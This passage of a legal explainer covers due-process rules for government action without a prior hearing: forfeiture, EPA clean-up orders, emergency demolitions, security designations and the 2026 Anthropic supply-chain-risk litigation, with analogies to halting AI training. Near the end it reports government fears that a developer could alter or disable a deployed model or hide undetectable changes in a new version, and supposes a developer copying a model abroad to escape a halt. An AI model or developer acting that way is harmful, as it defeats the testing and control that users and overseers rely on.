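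He also defined the government's interest more narrowly than the government wanted. Its general interest in forfeiting drug dealers' property did not count, since it could still do that after a hearing. What mattered was its interest in having the house *before* the hearing. It had three legitimate concerns about that period, and the U.S. Supreme Court found a less drastic way to deal with each:

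| What might happen before the hearing | What the government could do instead of seizing the house |
|---|---|
| Good might sell it | File a *lis pendens*, a public notice that warns buyers about the lawsuit |
| Good might destroy it | Get a restraining order, without warning him if there was evidence that he would do so |
| Someone might use it for more crimes | Get ordinary search and arrest warrants |

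The government could still seize land without a prior hearing in an emergency, but it would have to show that measures like these would not work. Holding the hearing first also put little burden on the government, because Good was already entitled to a hearing before he permanently lost the property. The government would usually only have to hold that hearing before the seizure.

The argument changes how to count the cost of delay in the *Mathews* comparison. Suppose, with invented figures, that waiting for a hearing would expose the public to an expected loss of $50,000, and that a $1,000 restraining order would prevent nine-tenths of it. The government should then count the cost of waiting as $6,000, which is the cost of the order plus the remaining $5,000 of expected loss. A developer facing a training halt could similarly argue that officials should first try forbidding the model's release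 or placing inspectors at the data centre. Those measures would not help if the danger came from the training itself.

Chief Justice Fuller had reasoned similarly in his dissent in *Lawton*, the fishing-net case. Kennedy went further by asking whether officials needed to take the property at all.

### The government's share of the proceeds

Kennedy thought a neutral hearing especially important because the government stood to gain financially from forfeitures. In a footnote, he quoted a 1990 memorandum in which the Attorney General urged federal prosecutors to increase them. The Attorney General warned that missing the Justice Department's $470 million projection would expose the forfeiture programme to criticism.

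The memorandum shows why an agency that profits from its own decisions might want to make more of them, but it came after the seizure of Good's house, so it is not evidence that anybody seized the house to meet a target. A training halt would bring the government no money, so a developer could rely less on this part of the case unless officials wanted the computers or the model for themselves.

The government also could not claim that it urgently needed revenue from the house. The Supreme Court had allowed summary seizures for unpaid taxes in the 19th century, but Kennedy attributed those decisions to the government's dependence on prompt payment. As late as 1902, liquor, customs and tobacco taxes supplied nearly three-quarters of federal revenue. He read *Phillips* as resting on the taxpayer's opportunity to contest the tax before an administrative board, which officials could bypass only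 if they found that delay would jeopardise collection. That reading makes *Phillips* much weaker support for acting without any hearing.

### The four dissenters

Chief Justice William Rehnquist, joined by Justice Antonin Scalia, found it paradoxical that police could jail a suspect on a magistrate's finding of probable cause but could not take his house on the same finding. Kennedy answered that an arrest is only the first step in a criminal process with many other safeguards. Rehnquist also accused the majority of casting doubt on tax collection and quoted the "mere postponement" sentence from *Phillips*.

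The dissenters had a good point that the yacht's mobility was only one of the three reasons the Court gave in 1974. The other two, the public interest and the role of officials, applied equally to Good's house. A building can also burn down before the hearing. Kennedy could reply that a restraining order would deal with that risk, but an order gives little protection against an owner willing to disobey it.

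Justice Sandra Day O'Connor focused on Good's own circumstances. He had been convicted of a drug offence involving the property, he was not living there, and his tenants stayed. Until the forfeiture hearing he lost only rent, which she considered similar to the loss of money in *$8,850*. At an earlier hearing the government would have had to show only probable cause, which a magistrate judge had already found. She also expected more owners to contest forfeitures if they could keep their property in the meantime.

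Justice Clarence Thomas shared the majority's concern for property rights and was disturbed by how broad the forfeiture law had become. But he saw little purpose in notifying a man whose conviction had already alerted him to the problem. He also doubted that the government had needed revenue more urgently in the 19th century than in 1993.

O'Connor and Thomas were probably right that a hearing would have done little for Good. Kennedy replied that "fair procedures are not confined to the innocent", and that the Court was judging the legality of the seizure, not the strength of the government's case. Judging a procedure by how it works in cases generally, which had helped the government in *Mathews*, helped a guilty owner in *Good* because the procedure also applied to innocent owners.

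### Testing the pattern on the cases that went the other way

These cases suggest that the Court asks whether waiting for a hearing would defeat the purpose of acting, and whether a lesser step would protect the public in the meantime. The plaintiffs could sue Sniadach and Doehr without first freezing their property, the Cleveland school board could have suspended Loudermill with pay, and Good's land could not be moved.

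It does less well with the cases below, in all of which the Court let the government act before a hearing.

| Case | Would waiting defeat the purpose? | Would a lesser step serve? | Does the pattern predict the result? |
|---|---|---|---|
| *North American*: frozen poultry | Doubtful | Yes: guarding the barrels | No |
| *Fahey*: savings association | Yes: notice could start a run | Doubtful | Yes |
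| *Ewing*: vitamin booklet | No | Yes: a single suit | No |
| *Calero-Toledo*: yacht | Yes: it could sail away | Doubtful: holding it in port is a seizure too | Yes |
| *Dixon*: repeat traffic offender | No: the state took 67 days | Perhaps: a restricted permit | No |
| *Hodel*: dangerous mine | Yes for a failing dam, less clearly for mud in a stream | Sometimes: stopping part of the mine | Partly |
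| *Homar*: arrested police officer | Yes: he would have stayed on duty | Yes: suspension with pay | No |

The Court may have become stricter over time, which could explain the poultry and vitamin cases, since they predate *Sniadach*, but not *Dixon* and *Homar*, which came after it. *Homar* is particularly hard to reconcile with that explanation, because the university could have used the measure that White had recommended in *Loudermill*, and the Court did not require it to.

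A better, though incomplete, explanation for those two is that the government had reliable grounds for acting. Courts had already convicted Love, and independent police had charged Homar. The government had even better grounds in *Good*, where the owner had pleaded guilty and a magistrate judge had approved the seizure, yet the Court still required a hearing first.

The cases are easier to reconcile if one also asks whether the law allowed the person a defence that nobody had yet considered. Love had none, because his convictions settled the matter under the state's rules. But an uninsured driver in Georgia might not have been at fault, and the owner of a house might not have known about the drugs. This distinction still does not explain *Mackey*, where a driver could genuinely dispute whether he had refused the breath test, or *Ewing*, where the company had never had a chance to defend its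 booklet.

The argument about lesser measures also has a narrower basis than the general argument about urgency. By a one-vote majority, the Court in *Good* required the government to rule out lesser measures before seizing land for civil forfeiture. In *Hodel*, Marshall had upheld the cessation orders without asking whether a lesser measure would have protected the public. A developer could ask a court to extend *Good* to a training halt, but the government would answer that *Hodel* also concerned an order to stop a dangerous activity and did not require the government to rule out lesser measures.

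## Orders backed by accumulating penalties: EPA clean-up orders

A mine operator who receives a cessation order must stop work at once. Congress gave the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) a less direct power over polluted land. EPA can order a company to clean up a site without first holding a hearing, but it must go to court to force the company to do the work or to collect any money from it. Most companies obey anyway, because a company that refuses and then loses in court can owe a very large sum.

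The EPA's power to order clean-ups comes from the Comprehensive Environmental Response, Compensation, and Liability Act of 1980 (CERCLA). Lawyers call these orders "unilateral administrative orders", or unilateral orders for short. General Electric, which had received at least 68 of these orders, spent more than ten years arguing that they violated due process.

### What EPA must find

Section 106 of the Act, codified in the U.S. Code as *Abatement actions*, requires a finding that "there may be an imminent and substantial endangerment" to public health, welfare or the environment from an actual or threatened release of a hazardous substance. The words "may be" make this standard easier to meet than the one an inspector must meet to close a mine.

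A company usually knows the order is coming. Before issuing it, EPA must compile a record and choose a remedy, as Judge Tatel explains in *Gen. Electric Co. v. Jackson* (2010). For a long-term clean-up, it must also notify the companies it thinks are responsible, take comments, offer a public meeting and answer significant criticisms. So a company can normally respond in writing before the order, much as George Eldridge could before his disability benefits stopped. But no neutral official decides beforehand whether the company is responsible or whether the remedy makes sense. The Act also imposes strict liability on several groups, including former owners of a site and firms that arranged for someone else to dump their waste there, so a company may have to pay even if it was careful.

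EPA can instead negotiate a settlement, do the work itself with money from a federal fund called the Superfund and sue for the cost, or ask a federal judge to order the clean-up. Going to a judge would give the company a hearing first.

### Comply or refuse

A company that thinks the order is wrong cannot simply sue. Under section 113(h) of the U.S. Code's version of the Act, "No Federal court shall have jurisdiction" to review a unilateral order, with a few exceptions. In practice, the company has two ways to reach a judge:

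| | If the company complies | If the company refuses |
|---|---|---|
| How it reaches a court | It finishes the work and asks EPA for reimbursement within 60 days. If EPA refuses, it has 30 days to sue. | It waits for EPA to sue, either to enforce the order or to recover the cost of doing the work itself. |
| What the court decides | The company must prove that it was not liable, or show from EPA's record that the remedy was arbitrary or unlawful. | The judge decides liability afresh, and asks whether EPA's choice of remedy was arbitrary. |
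| If the company was not liable | It recovers its reasonable costs, with interest. | It owes nothing. |
| If the company loses | It bears the cost of the clean-up. | It bears the cost of the clean-up and may owe daily fines and punitive damages. |

A company that was liable but shows that part of the remedy was arbitrary gets back only what it spent on that part.

The text of section 106 sets the maximum fine at $25,000 a day. Inflation adjustments had raised it to $37,500 by 2010 and have raised it further since. The fines accumulate until EPA sues, which can take up to six years, as Tatel notes. At the 2010 rate, six years of fines would come to about $82 million.

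If a party refuses a clean-up order and EPA does the work itself, the U.S. Code's *The Public Health and Welfare* allows punitive damages of one to three times what the Superfund spent as a result. A federal appeals court held that these damages are added to the clean-up costs, according to the Environmental Law Reporter's *United States v. Parsons* (1991), so the government can recover up to four times its costs.

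The company owes neither penalty if it had "sufficient cause" to refuse the order. Even if a judge finds that it did not, the judge can reduce the penalties or impose none.

Some invented figures show how much depends on these protections. Suppose that a clean-up costs $10 million and that the company has an 80% chance of showing it is not liable. Ignoring interest and lawyers' fees:

- If it complies, it has a 20% chance of never recovering its $10 million, an expected loss of $2 million.
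- If it refuses and would face every penalty at the 2010 maximum for six years, it has a 20% chance of owing about $122 million, an expected loss of $24.4 million.
- If it refuses and can count on a judge to accept that a company with such a strong case had sufficient cause, it has a 20% chance of owing $10 million. Its expected loss is again $2 million, and it keeps its money in the meantime.

A company that trusts the defence can therefore risk refusing the order, but one that does not will probably do the work, even if it is fairly sure that EPA has ordered the wrong company to do it.

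### The rule from Ex parte Young

The Supreme Court had faced this problem in *Ex parte Young* (1908). Minnesota had lowered the rates that railways could charge, and had threatened companies and their employees with such heavy fines and prison terms that nobody was likely to risk a test case. The Court held that a state may not set penalties so high as "to intimidate the company and its officers from resorting to the courts", since a right to challenge a law is worth little if losing would ruin the challenger.

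The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia explained in *General Electric Company v. Lisa Jackson* (2009) that a law with heavy penalties may survive under this rule if it does not penalise people who challenge it in good faith. The Supreme Court had upheld wartime price controls in *Yakus* partly because a beef dealer could stop selling while he protested. The recipient of a clean-up order has no such safe option, because doing nothing violates the order.

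Several appeals courts have held that the "sufficient cause" defence solves the problem by protecting companies that refuse in good faith. In *Solid State Circuits v. EPA* (1987), one of these courts worried that neither EPA nor the courts had yet defined the phrase, so it put the burden on EPA to prove that the company had lacked sufficient cause.

### General Electric's challenge

General Electric sued in November 2000, and the district court first dismissed the case under section 113(h). The D.C. Circuit (2004), the federal appeals court in Washington, described that section as a provision on the timing of judicial review and revived the suit. It held that the section bars challenges to particular orders but not challenges to the statute itself or to EPA's general practice, because those do not delay the clean-up of any particular site.

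In 2005 the district court upheld the statute as written, because a company could refuse to comply and EPA could then take nothing from it without going to court. The court added that the Constitution would allow EPA to act before a hearing in a true emergency. But it let General Electric try to prove that companies had no real choice in practice, and the parties spent more than two years gathering evidence.

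General Electric said four EPA practices frightened companies into obeying. EPA asked for the maximum penalties, sought several penalties for violations at a single site, called companies that refused to comply "recalcitrant", and had rejected the Justice Department's advice to cap the daily fines.

In 2009 Judge John Bates answered that none of this mattered much, because a judge would decide what the company owed. One court had set a fine of $750 a day with no punitive damages, and another had set $100 a day. Courts had given the government what it asked for in two other cases, but those defendants had barely contested the amount or had not taken part. He thought EPA's refusal to say what counts as sufficient cause might be "poor policy", but interpreting the phrase was the courts' job.

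This answer is reasonable for a company that has already lost in court. It is less helpful to a company deciding whether to refuse an order, because lawyers can say that other judges were lenient but cannot promise that the next one will be. EPA also decides alone when to sue, and the fines grow while it waits, although Bates noted that General Electric had no evidence that EPA routinely waited as long as possible.

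### How often companies refuse

The parties also disagreed about whether companies really had a choice about complying. General Electric had obeyed all 68 orders it received, but its own expert found that 189 of 5,422 recipients (3.5%) had refused between 1982 and 2006. Among the 1,638 most recent recipients, 4.6% had refused. Bates thought these refusals were enough to suggest that EPA was not forcing companies to comply.

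The figures do not settle the question, because refusals would be rare either if EPA's orders were nearly always right or if the penalties frightened everybody. Bates compared the rates with the errors that courts sometimes tolerate, but the rates do not measure EPA's errors. Measuring those would require working out how often EPA ordered the wrong company to pay or chose an indefensible remedy. It would be hard to tell whether EPA had erred when a company complied and never asked for its money back, since some companies may have decided that another lawsuit was not worth the trouble.

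The refusals may also have come mostly from companies unlike General Electric. Elsewhere in the opinion, Bates accepted that data on actual refusals were scarce because "very few publicly-traded firms" had refused. A small company close to bankruptcy may ignore a fine it could never pay. If many of the 189 were like that, they are little evidence of whether a large, solvent company feels free to refuse.

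### Falling share prices

General Electric also argued that an order harms a company before any judge reviews it, because investors sell the company's shares and lenders charge it more. Its expert, John Geweke, had too few actual refusals to study, so he looked at the letters that EPA sends to open settlement talks. Using data on 290 publicly traded companies in 1994, he estimated that a letter reduced a company's market value by $12.9 million on average. He projected that refusing to obey an order would reduce it by $76.4 million.

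Bates thought the second figure was too high because Geweke had assumed that fines would run at the maximum rate for five years and had not allowed for the chance that the company would win or that a judge would be lenient. But Bates accepted that refusing would somewhat reduce a company's share price and brand value, and he held that these losses counted as deprivations. He relied on *Doehr*, where the Supreme Court had counted a lien's effects on a homeowner's ability to sell or borrow.

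He did not count losses caused merely by EPA issuing an order. Share prices also fall when regulators announce a fraud investigation or a drug recall, and nobody thinks regulators must hold a hearing before each announcement. Even notice of the hearing that General Electric wanted might have lowered its share price. He then applied *Mathews* balancing and held that EPA's existing procedures were enough.

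The appeals court affirmed the result in 2010 but took a simpler view of the losses. Tatel wrote that "market reactions" to the order caused them, not the order itself, so the Due Process Clause did not protect against them. The company could get a hearing before it lost any money to compliance costs or penalties "by refusing to comply and forcing EPA to sue in federal court".

Tatel's view of the share price is easier to defend than Bates's. A lien like the one in *Doehr* changes the owner's legal position, because it attaches to the house and a buyer has to deal with it. A company's legal rights stay the same when investors value its shares less. An AI developer whose shares fell after a training halt would therefore have the same difficulty showing that the fall deprived it of property, though it could still challenge the halt itself.

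His point about the hearing depends on the strength of the sufficient-cause defence. Seyfarth's *U.S. EPA's Use of CERCLA Section 106 Administrative Orders Upheld*, a law firm's note on the decision, suggests that the ruling may have broadened that defence. If so, refusing an order became somewhat safer for other companies even though General Electric lost the case.

General Electric asked the Supreme Court to decide whether the losses were deprivations and whether the penalties coerced compliance, according to SCOTUSblog's *General Electric Co. v. Jackson*. The Court's docket shows that it denied the petition on 6 June 2011. A denial does not mean the justices agreed with the appeals court.

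### Reardon and the lien on contaminated land

EPA had less success with another CERCLA power, which let it put a lien on contaminated property to secure its clean-up costs. Paul and John Reardon owned land in Norwood, Massachusetts, part of which contained polychlorinated biphenyls (PCBs), which are toxic industrial chemicals. EPA filed notice of a lien without giving them a hearing. According to the Environmental Law Reporter's *Reardon v. United States*, the Reardons objected that they were innocent landowners and that the lien covered parcels that had not been part of the clean-up.

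The trial court ruled that section 113(h) barred it from hearing those two objections, and that a lien did not take a significant enough interest to require a hearing. While the appeal was pending, the Supreme Court decided *Doehr*. In October 1991 the full First Circuit, the federal appeals court in Boston, relied on *Doehr* to hold that the lien provisions violated due process. But it agreed that it could not yet consider whether the Reardons were innocent or whether the lien was too broad.

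The Justice Department decided not to ask the Supreme Court to review the ruling against the government, and it informed the Senate's lawyer in a letter titled *Paul D. Reardon et al. v. United States*.

A lien that left the Reardons in possession of their land was unconstitutional, while an order to spend millions of dollars was constitutional. The two decisions are consistent because they involve different powers to act without a judge. A lien encumbers the property as soon as EPA files it, and the Reardons could not prevent this by refusing to cooperate. If a company refuses to obey a unilateral order, EPA must persuade a judge before it can take the company's money. By the same reasoning, General Electric's case would look much more like the Reardons' if the penalties made refusal unrealistic.

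### Sackett and early review

In *Sackett v. EPA* (2012), the Supreme Court held unanimously that some recipients of EPA orders could sue at once, without waiting for EPA to take them to court. Chantell and Michael Sackett had begun preparing a lot in Idaho for a house when EPA ordered them to restore it under the Clean Water Act, because it said they had filled in protected wetlands. Ignoring the order could lead to large daily fines.

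The Court based its ruling on the Administrative Procedure Act, which generally lets people challenge an agency's final action in court if they have no other adequate remedy. The Clean Water Act did not take that right away. The Court therefore did not need to decide whether making the Sacketts wait would have violated due process.

General Electric had filed a brief supporting the Sacketts, but their victory did not allow the same kind of suit under CERCLA, because section 113(h) expressly bars it. Crowell & Moring's *Ninth Circuit Rejects CERCLA Citizen Suit Jurisdiction Over Pursuit of UAO Penalties* describes a case in which the plaintiff, Pakootas, asked a court to impose penalties for disobeying a unilateral order. He argued that section 113(h) governs only when a suit may begin. The federal appeals court for the western states held instead that it limits the courts' power to hear the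 case, so a judge may not make an exception, even for someone who wants EPA's order enforced more strictly.

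## How courts test a claim of emergency

A company that receives an EPA clean-up order can refuse to comply and wait for a judge to review it. The owner of a building that a city demolishes within hours cannot, so a judge considers whether there was an emergency only after the demolition. *Hodel* did not settle how a court should review an inspector's claim that a particular danger required immediate action.

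Lower courts have given local officials a good deal of freedom when a building looked dangerous, but have asked for a more specific explanation when the federal government put an organisation on a national-security list. In 2026 two courts reached opposite results on such a designation of Anthropic, the developer of the AI model Claude.

### A car crashes into a bar

On 1 September 1994 a driver crashed through the front of a bar in Middletown, New York. The bar was on the ground floor of one of two adjoining buildings owned by Stephen Catanzaro. According to the Second Circuit's *Catanzaro v. Weiden* (1999), a police officer heard the building creak and saw it start to buckle. When the city's public works commissioner, Alfred Fusco, arrived at least an hour later, the front wall, which stood five feet from the street and close to power lines, had one-inch cracks. Fusco and two colleagues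 decided to pull the building down at once, and the work began that afternoon.

The next day, city officials and a private engineer found damage to the wall the two buildings shared. They told Catanzaro that he had to repair the second building immediately or lose it. He could not afford the repairs and signed a consent form, though he later said the city had coerced him. The city demolished that building too.

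Catanzaro sued. His engineer, who had seen only photographs of the scene, found little or no buckling in them. The engineer said the columns the car had knocked out supported only the facade, and that Fusco had not checked the floor joists or calculated whether the building might collapse. Catanzaro also claimed that the mayor wanted to get rid of low-income housing and had called the demolition "instant urban renewal".

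The appeals court first ruled for Catanzaro in 1998. In its opinion, reproduced on Justia, the court treated a disputed emergency as a question of fact that the trial judge should not have decided without a trial. One of the three judges then became gravely ill, and a new panel reheard the case and ruled for the city in July 1999.

The new panel asked whether Fusco could reasonably have believed there was an emergency, not whether one existed. When an official has "competent evidence" for that belief, skipping the prior hearing violates due process only if his decision was arbitrary or an abuse of discretion. The Second Circuit assumed that the building had been sound, but the city still won because nobody disputed that the car had destroyed a column, damaged a beam and left a large crack in the facade.

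Judge Fred Parker reasoned that officials who could be liable for every honest mistake would hesitate, leaving the public in danger. He also thought that a stricter rule would almost force an official to hold a hearing on whether there was an emergency to find out whether he had to hold a hearing. The second argument is weaker than it seems, because a judge or jury can decide afterward whether there was an emergency, as Justice Peckham expected in the poultry case. The choice of rule decides who pays when an official makes a reasonable mistake. In *Catanzaro*, the owner could still seek compensation under state law, and he did not claim that those remedies were inadequate.

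Parker stretched *Hodel* by taking his deferential approach from it. The mine operators in that case had challenged a statute as written, whereas Catanzaro accepted the city's emergency procedure and objected only to its use on his buildings. Parker's reasoning also fits the first building better than the second. He stressed that the city had not caused the accident, but Catanzaro alleged that the city's contractor had wrecked the shared wall with a backhoe. Officials had also had a night to think about the second building.

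### Mould in the basements

In *Elsmere Park Club, L.P. v. Town of Elsmere* (2008), the Third Circuit adopted the same test in a case where the danger developed more slowly and the investigation was less thorough. Elsmere Park Club owned 39 small apartment buildings in Delaware. The basement apartments had been empty since a flood in 1989, and the company had sealed them on the town's instructions.

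On Tuesday 1 October 2002 a town inspector smelled mould during a routine visit. He returned that Friday with a state health official, opened the basements of two buildings, and found mould, leaks and raw sewage. The state's chief toxicologist thought spores were probably travelling up through pipe shafts and air ducts into the occupied flats. On the advice of the toxicologist and the health official, the inspector condemned both buildings and moved the residents out. By the following Thursday the town had condemned all but one of the 39 buildings.

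The trial judge held that the town had not shown an emergency, because nobody had inspected an occupied flat or taken an air sample and the record did not identify the type of mould. The Third Circuit was troubled by the failure to check the occupied flats, but it reversed that finding because the inspector had relied on experts and the mould was undisputed. It wrote that "perfection or near perfection is not the standard" when delay could seriously damage people's health.

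The expert advice is a good reason to excuse the first two evacuations. It is a weaker excuse for the lack of any hearing for buildings the town condemned up to six days later, since the owner could have answered in writing over the weekend. However, the owner asked a Delaware court to stop the condemnations while they were under way, and the court promptly held a hearing and refused.

The owner then lost its due process claim on another ground, its failure to pursue an appeal. The town code provided for an appeal to a "Board of Building Appeals" that did not exist. The town's lawyer explained that its Board of Adjustment did that job, but the owner abandoned its appeal and sold the flats cheaply. The appeals court held that someone who skips an adequate later hearing cannot complain that the government failed to provide one. Whether due process required a *prior* hearing had to be decided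 first, because no later hearing could have made up for the lack of a required prior one.

Under this standard, an official who halted a training run on the advice of government experts would have a fair chance of success, even if the experts' tests were incomplete. But the experts in Elsmere were looking at mould and sewage that were already there, and experts predicting what a model might do after further training would have less evidence.

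### What defeats the deference

One way an owner can still win is to show bad faith. In *Armendariz v. Penman* (1994), the federal appeals court for the western states wrote that the reason for allowing emergency action disappears if officials know there is no emergency or recklessly disregard the facts. (The court later vacated part of that decision on other grounds.) The person who made the decision must be the one who acted in bad faith. The mayor's remark did not help Catanzaro because the city's charter left the decision to Fusco.

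A challenger can also dispute the facts on which the official relied. Inverse Condemnation, a law blog, contrasts *Catanzaro* with *Burtnieks v. City of New York* (1983), in which the same court, the Second Circuit, held that the city could not win without a jury trial. In a more recent appeal, No. 25-762, the Second Circuit sent claims over an emergency demolition back to the trial court because the parties disputed whether the circumstances justified it. The commissioner could not use qualified immunity to avoid those claims at that stage. *Catanzaro* therefore protects officials who draw a reasonable inference from agreed facts, such as a visible crack, but gives them less protection when the facts are in dispute.

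An official also needs a law that lets him act first. The town's notices in *Elsmere* cited a section of its code on ordinary condemnations, though its lawyers later relied partly on the emergency section. The Third Circuit thought this made no difference, because both sections let the inspector order people out immediately. Deference depends on whether the law gives the official discretion to act urgently, whichever section the notice cites.

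Two other federal appeals courts defer even more. *Harris v. City of Akron* (1994) and *Herwins v. City of Revere* (1998) held in effect that when an official uses a valid emergency law by mistake, the owner's only protection is the later remedy. The Third Circuit rejected that view because it conflicts with the Supreme Court's warning in *Hodel* about a "pattern of abuse and arbitrary action". The Third Circuit was right, because a court can hardly detect a pattern of abuse if it never examines individual decisions.

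### Losing a reputation and a legal right

The government can also harm an organisation by labelling it. A label alone does not usually deprive it of liberty or property, so the organisation has to show what lawyers call "stigma-plus".

The idea comes from *Wisconsin v. Constantineau* (1971). A police chief posted notices in a town's liquor shops forbidding them to sell alcohol to a named woman. This disgraced her and took away a right that other residents had. The Supreme Court held that she should have been notified and given a chance to be heard first. It explained in *Paul v. Davis* (1976) that the ban on sales had been essential to that result.

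Under the D.C. Circuit's *Hesai Technology Co., Ltd v. United States Department of Defense* (2026), to meet the test a company must show damage to its reputation and either that the government took away a benefit to which it had a legal right, or that the stigma is so severe that it broadly shuts the company out of its trade. The court quoted this test from its own decision in General Electric's case.

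Whether a company claims that it was shut out of its trade or that it lost a legal right can decide a case. According to Notice & Comment, a blog on administrative law, the drone maker DJI relied only on being shut out of its trade when it challenged its listing as a "Chinese military company". It lost its due process claim, though it won on another ground. Four days later Hesai, which makes laser sensors for cars, won its due process claim over the same list by relying on a lost legal right, since federal law barred listed companies from certain government contracts and grants. Hesai did not have to name a contract that it wanted.

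Stigma-plus lets companies plead a loss of liberty as well as property, despite older decisions on the Fourteenth Amendment. The D.C. Circuit treats barring a corporation from bidding for government contracts as a deprivation of liberty under the Fifth Amendment.

### Notice and evidence before a designation

Once a company has a protected interest, the government must explain why it could not hear the company first. The leading case is *National Council of Resistance of Iran v. Department of State*, or *NCRI* (2001), in which two organisations challenged their designation as a foreign terrorist organisation. The D.C. Circuit held that when the Secretary of State had tentatively decided to designate them, she had to:

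1. tell them so;
2. give them the unclassified evidence on which she meant to rely;
3. let them answer it, at least in writing.

All this had to happen before the designation, unless she showed a "particularized need" to wait. The government argued that national security was reason enough to wait. The court agreed that the government could keep classified material secret, but held that the subject of national security did not by itself justify postponing the hearing.

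The D.C. Circuit applied these requirements again in *Ralls Corp. v. CFIUS* (2014), where the President had prohibited a company from acquiring four others. (CFIUS is the committee that reviews foreign investment for security risks.) The requirements therefore apply even to a presidential order under a national-security statute.

The government can meet the requirement if a warning would defeat the purpose of the action. In *Al Haramain Islamic Foundation v. U.S. Department of the Treasury* (2012), the federal appeals court for the western states recognised the risk of "asset flight", meaning that a suspected terrorist group could move its money if it learned that a freeze was coming. The yacht case involved the same problem. In *Palestine Information Office v. Shultz* (1988), the D.C. Circuit also let the government close a foreign mission without an advance hearing, because foreign relations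 can change quickly.

The government made a similar argument in *Hesai*, saying that companies with advance notice might hide their ties to foreign governments by spinning off assets or concealing who owned them. That worry is reasonable for some companies, but the D.C. Circuit found that the government had not explained how it applied to Hesai, whose shares traded publicly. The Defense Department had also already listed Hesai in January 2024. In October, while Hesai was suing over that listing, the department withdrew it and immediately issued a new one, so a warning could hardly have surprised the company.

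The government also argued that the error was harmless because Hesai had not identified the evidence it would have submitted. The court answered that nobody could be sure what difference a response would have made, partly because Hesai had never been able to answer the government's evidence. It reversed the trial court and sent the case back to give the company a proper opportunity to respond.

Courts ask a stricter question in these cases than in *Catanzaro*. An official who designates a company must explain why notifying that particular company would do harm, whereas one who condemns a building must have had reason to think the danger was urgent. Part of the difference is the time available. The Delaware inspector was dealing with mould below people's homes, while a department that spends several months compiling a file on a company can usually take the time to send a letter. A training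 halt could resemble either. If the government feared that a warned developer would copy its model to computers abroad, for example, *NCRI* suggests that it would have to explain why it expected this developer to do so.

### The dispute between Anthropic and the Department of War

The fullest application of these rules to an AI developer is the Northern District of California's *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (2026). (The Department of War is the administration's name for the Defense Department.) Defense agencies had used Claude since 2024, under terms that prohibited using it for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 the department demanded permission for "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those two.

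On 24 February 2026 Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it did not, he said, he would designate it a "supply chain risk", or he might invoke the Defense Production Act, a law on essential supplies, to make it provide Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly refused on 26 February.

The government then took three steps:

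- On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency, in a social media post, to stop using Anthropic's technology, with up to six months for some to phase it out.
- A little over an hour later Hegseth posted that nobody who did business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. He also directed his department to designate the company a supply chain risk.
- On 3 March he signed the formal designation under 10 U.S.C. 3252, which covers the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a national-security computer system. Anthropic received the letter the next day and had 30 days to ask for reconsideration.

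Hegseth signed a parallel designation under a different statute, 41 U.S.C. 4713, which Anthropic had to challenge in the D.C. Circuit.

Anthropic sued on 9 March. On 26 March the Northern District of California temporarily blocked all three measures. The judge thought the lack of notice had probably violated due process, and that the measures looked like punishment for criticising the government in the press. Her order still let the department stop using Claude and choose another supplier. The government appealed but did not ask for an emergency order to restore the measures. Both sides later agreed to put the appeal on hold until the D.C. Circuit ruled.

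### The August judgment on due process

On 27 August the judge ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims, including retaliation for its speech and violation of section 3252. Her due process ruling relied heavily on *Hesai*, decided nine days earlier.

The judge first found a liberty interest under stigma-plus, because the government had publicly labelled Anthropic a potential saboteur and had taken away its right to compete for federal work and to do business with defence contractors. The government replied that Anthropic had suffered no real stigma, since its revenue had grown in the spring. The judge gave this little weight because the growth came after the injunction. The government also said that some agencies had not yet complied with the orders, but she thought their scope mattered more than how quickly agencies had carried them out.

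She then applied *Mathews* balancing. She accepted that both sides could have strong interests, and cited *Al Haramain* for the view that a court cannot balance them in the abstract. So she looked closely at the procedure the department had used and the evidence it had relied on.

The only analysis behind the section 3252 designation was a four-page memorandum by an under secretary, Emil Michael, dated 2 March. His main concern was that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour in the middle of a military operation. Anthropic submitted sworn statements that it could not, because it had no access to a model once the department had installed it and so could not alter it or shut it down. Any new version would be a new model, according to the statements, and the department would test it before using it. The government offered no evidence against this and stopped defending Michael's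 claim.

Anthropic learned what the memorandum said only after it sued, though a letter and a few days to answer would have been enough to correct the error. The judge could consider the company's sworn statements because review of a constitutional claim is not limited to the agency's file. In *Catanzaro*, by contrast, the owner's engineer could not change the result even if he was right, because the only issue was what the commissioner reasonably believed.

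The government's remaining technical argument, a better one, was that AI models are opaque, so a future version of Claude might contain a hidden change that testing would miss. The judge answered that the department tested each model and controlled when to install a new one. Even if tests can miss such changes, the department could have waited for Anthropic's reply before installing a new model, so this concern did not make the case urgent.

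The government also argued that Anthropic could seek reconsideration or sue afterward, and that section 3252 lets the department limit what it discloses. The judge accepted that officials can often use the section without a prior hearing, either because of a real emergency or because the target is a foreign adversary with no due process rights. But neither reason applied to Anthropic, and a need for secrecy could not explain the lack of notice, because the government had filed its whole record publicly.

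Anthropic did have some warning. Hegseth had threatened the designation three days before the deadline, and the two sides had argued about the contract for months. The judge answered that Anthropic knew the department disliked its contract terms, but that this did not give it notice of the alleged technical danger. This answer is convincing for the memorandum. It is weaker for the department's complaint that it could no longer trust a supplier that might restrict how the department used the product, since Anthropic had answered that complaint many times.

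The government's conduct also made its claim of urgency hard to believe. It planned to keep using Claude for up to six months, and on 4 March Michael wrote to Amodei that they were "very close" to a deal. The judge used that email mainly as evidence of retaliation, but if officials could negotiate with a supplier after designating it, they could probably have heard from it first.

### The parallel designation in Washington

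By contrast, the government won the D.C. Circuit case. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026) reports that on 8 April a three-judge panel refused to suspend the section 4713 designation while it considered the case. The panel accepted that Anthropic would probably "suffer some irreparable harm", and set an early argument for 19 May. On 25 September it upheld the designation by two votes to one. Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026) reports that Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the opinion, Judge Neomi Rao joined it and Judge Karen Henderson dissented.

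| | Section 3252 designation (California) | Section 4713 designation (D.C. Circuit) |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Interim ruling | Blocked on 26 March | Left in force on 8 April |
| Final ruling | Unlawful, 27 August | Upheld 2–1, 25 September |
| Due process claim | Succeeded | Failed |

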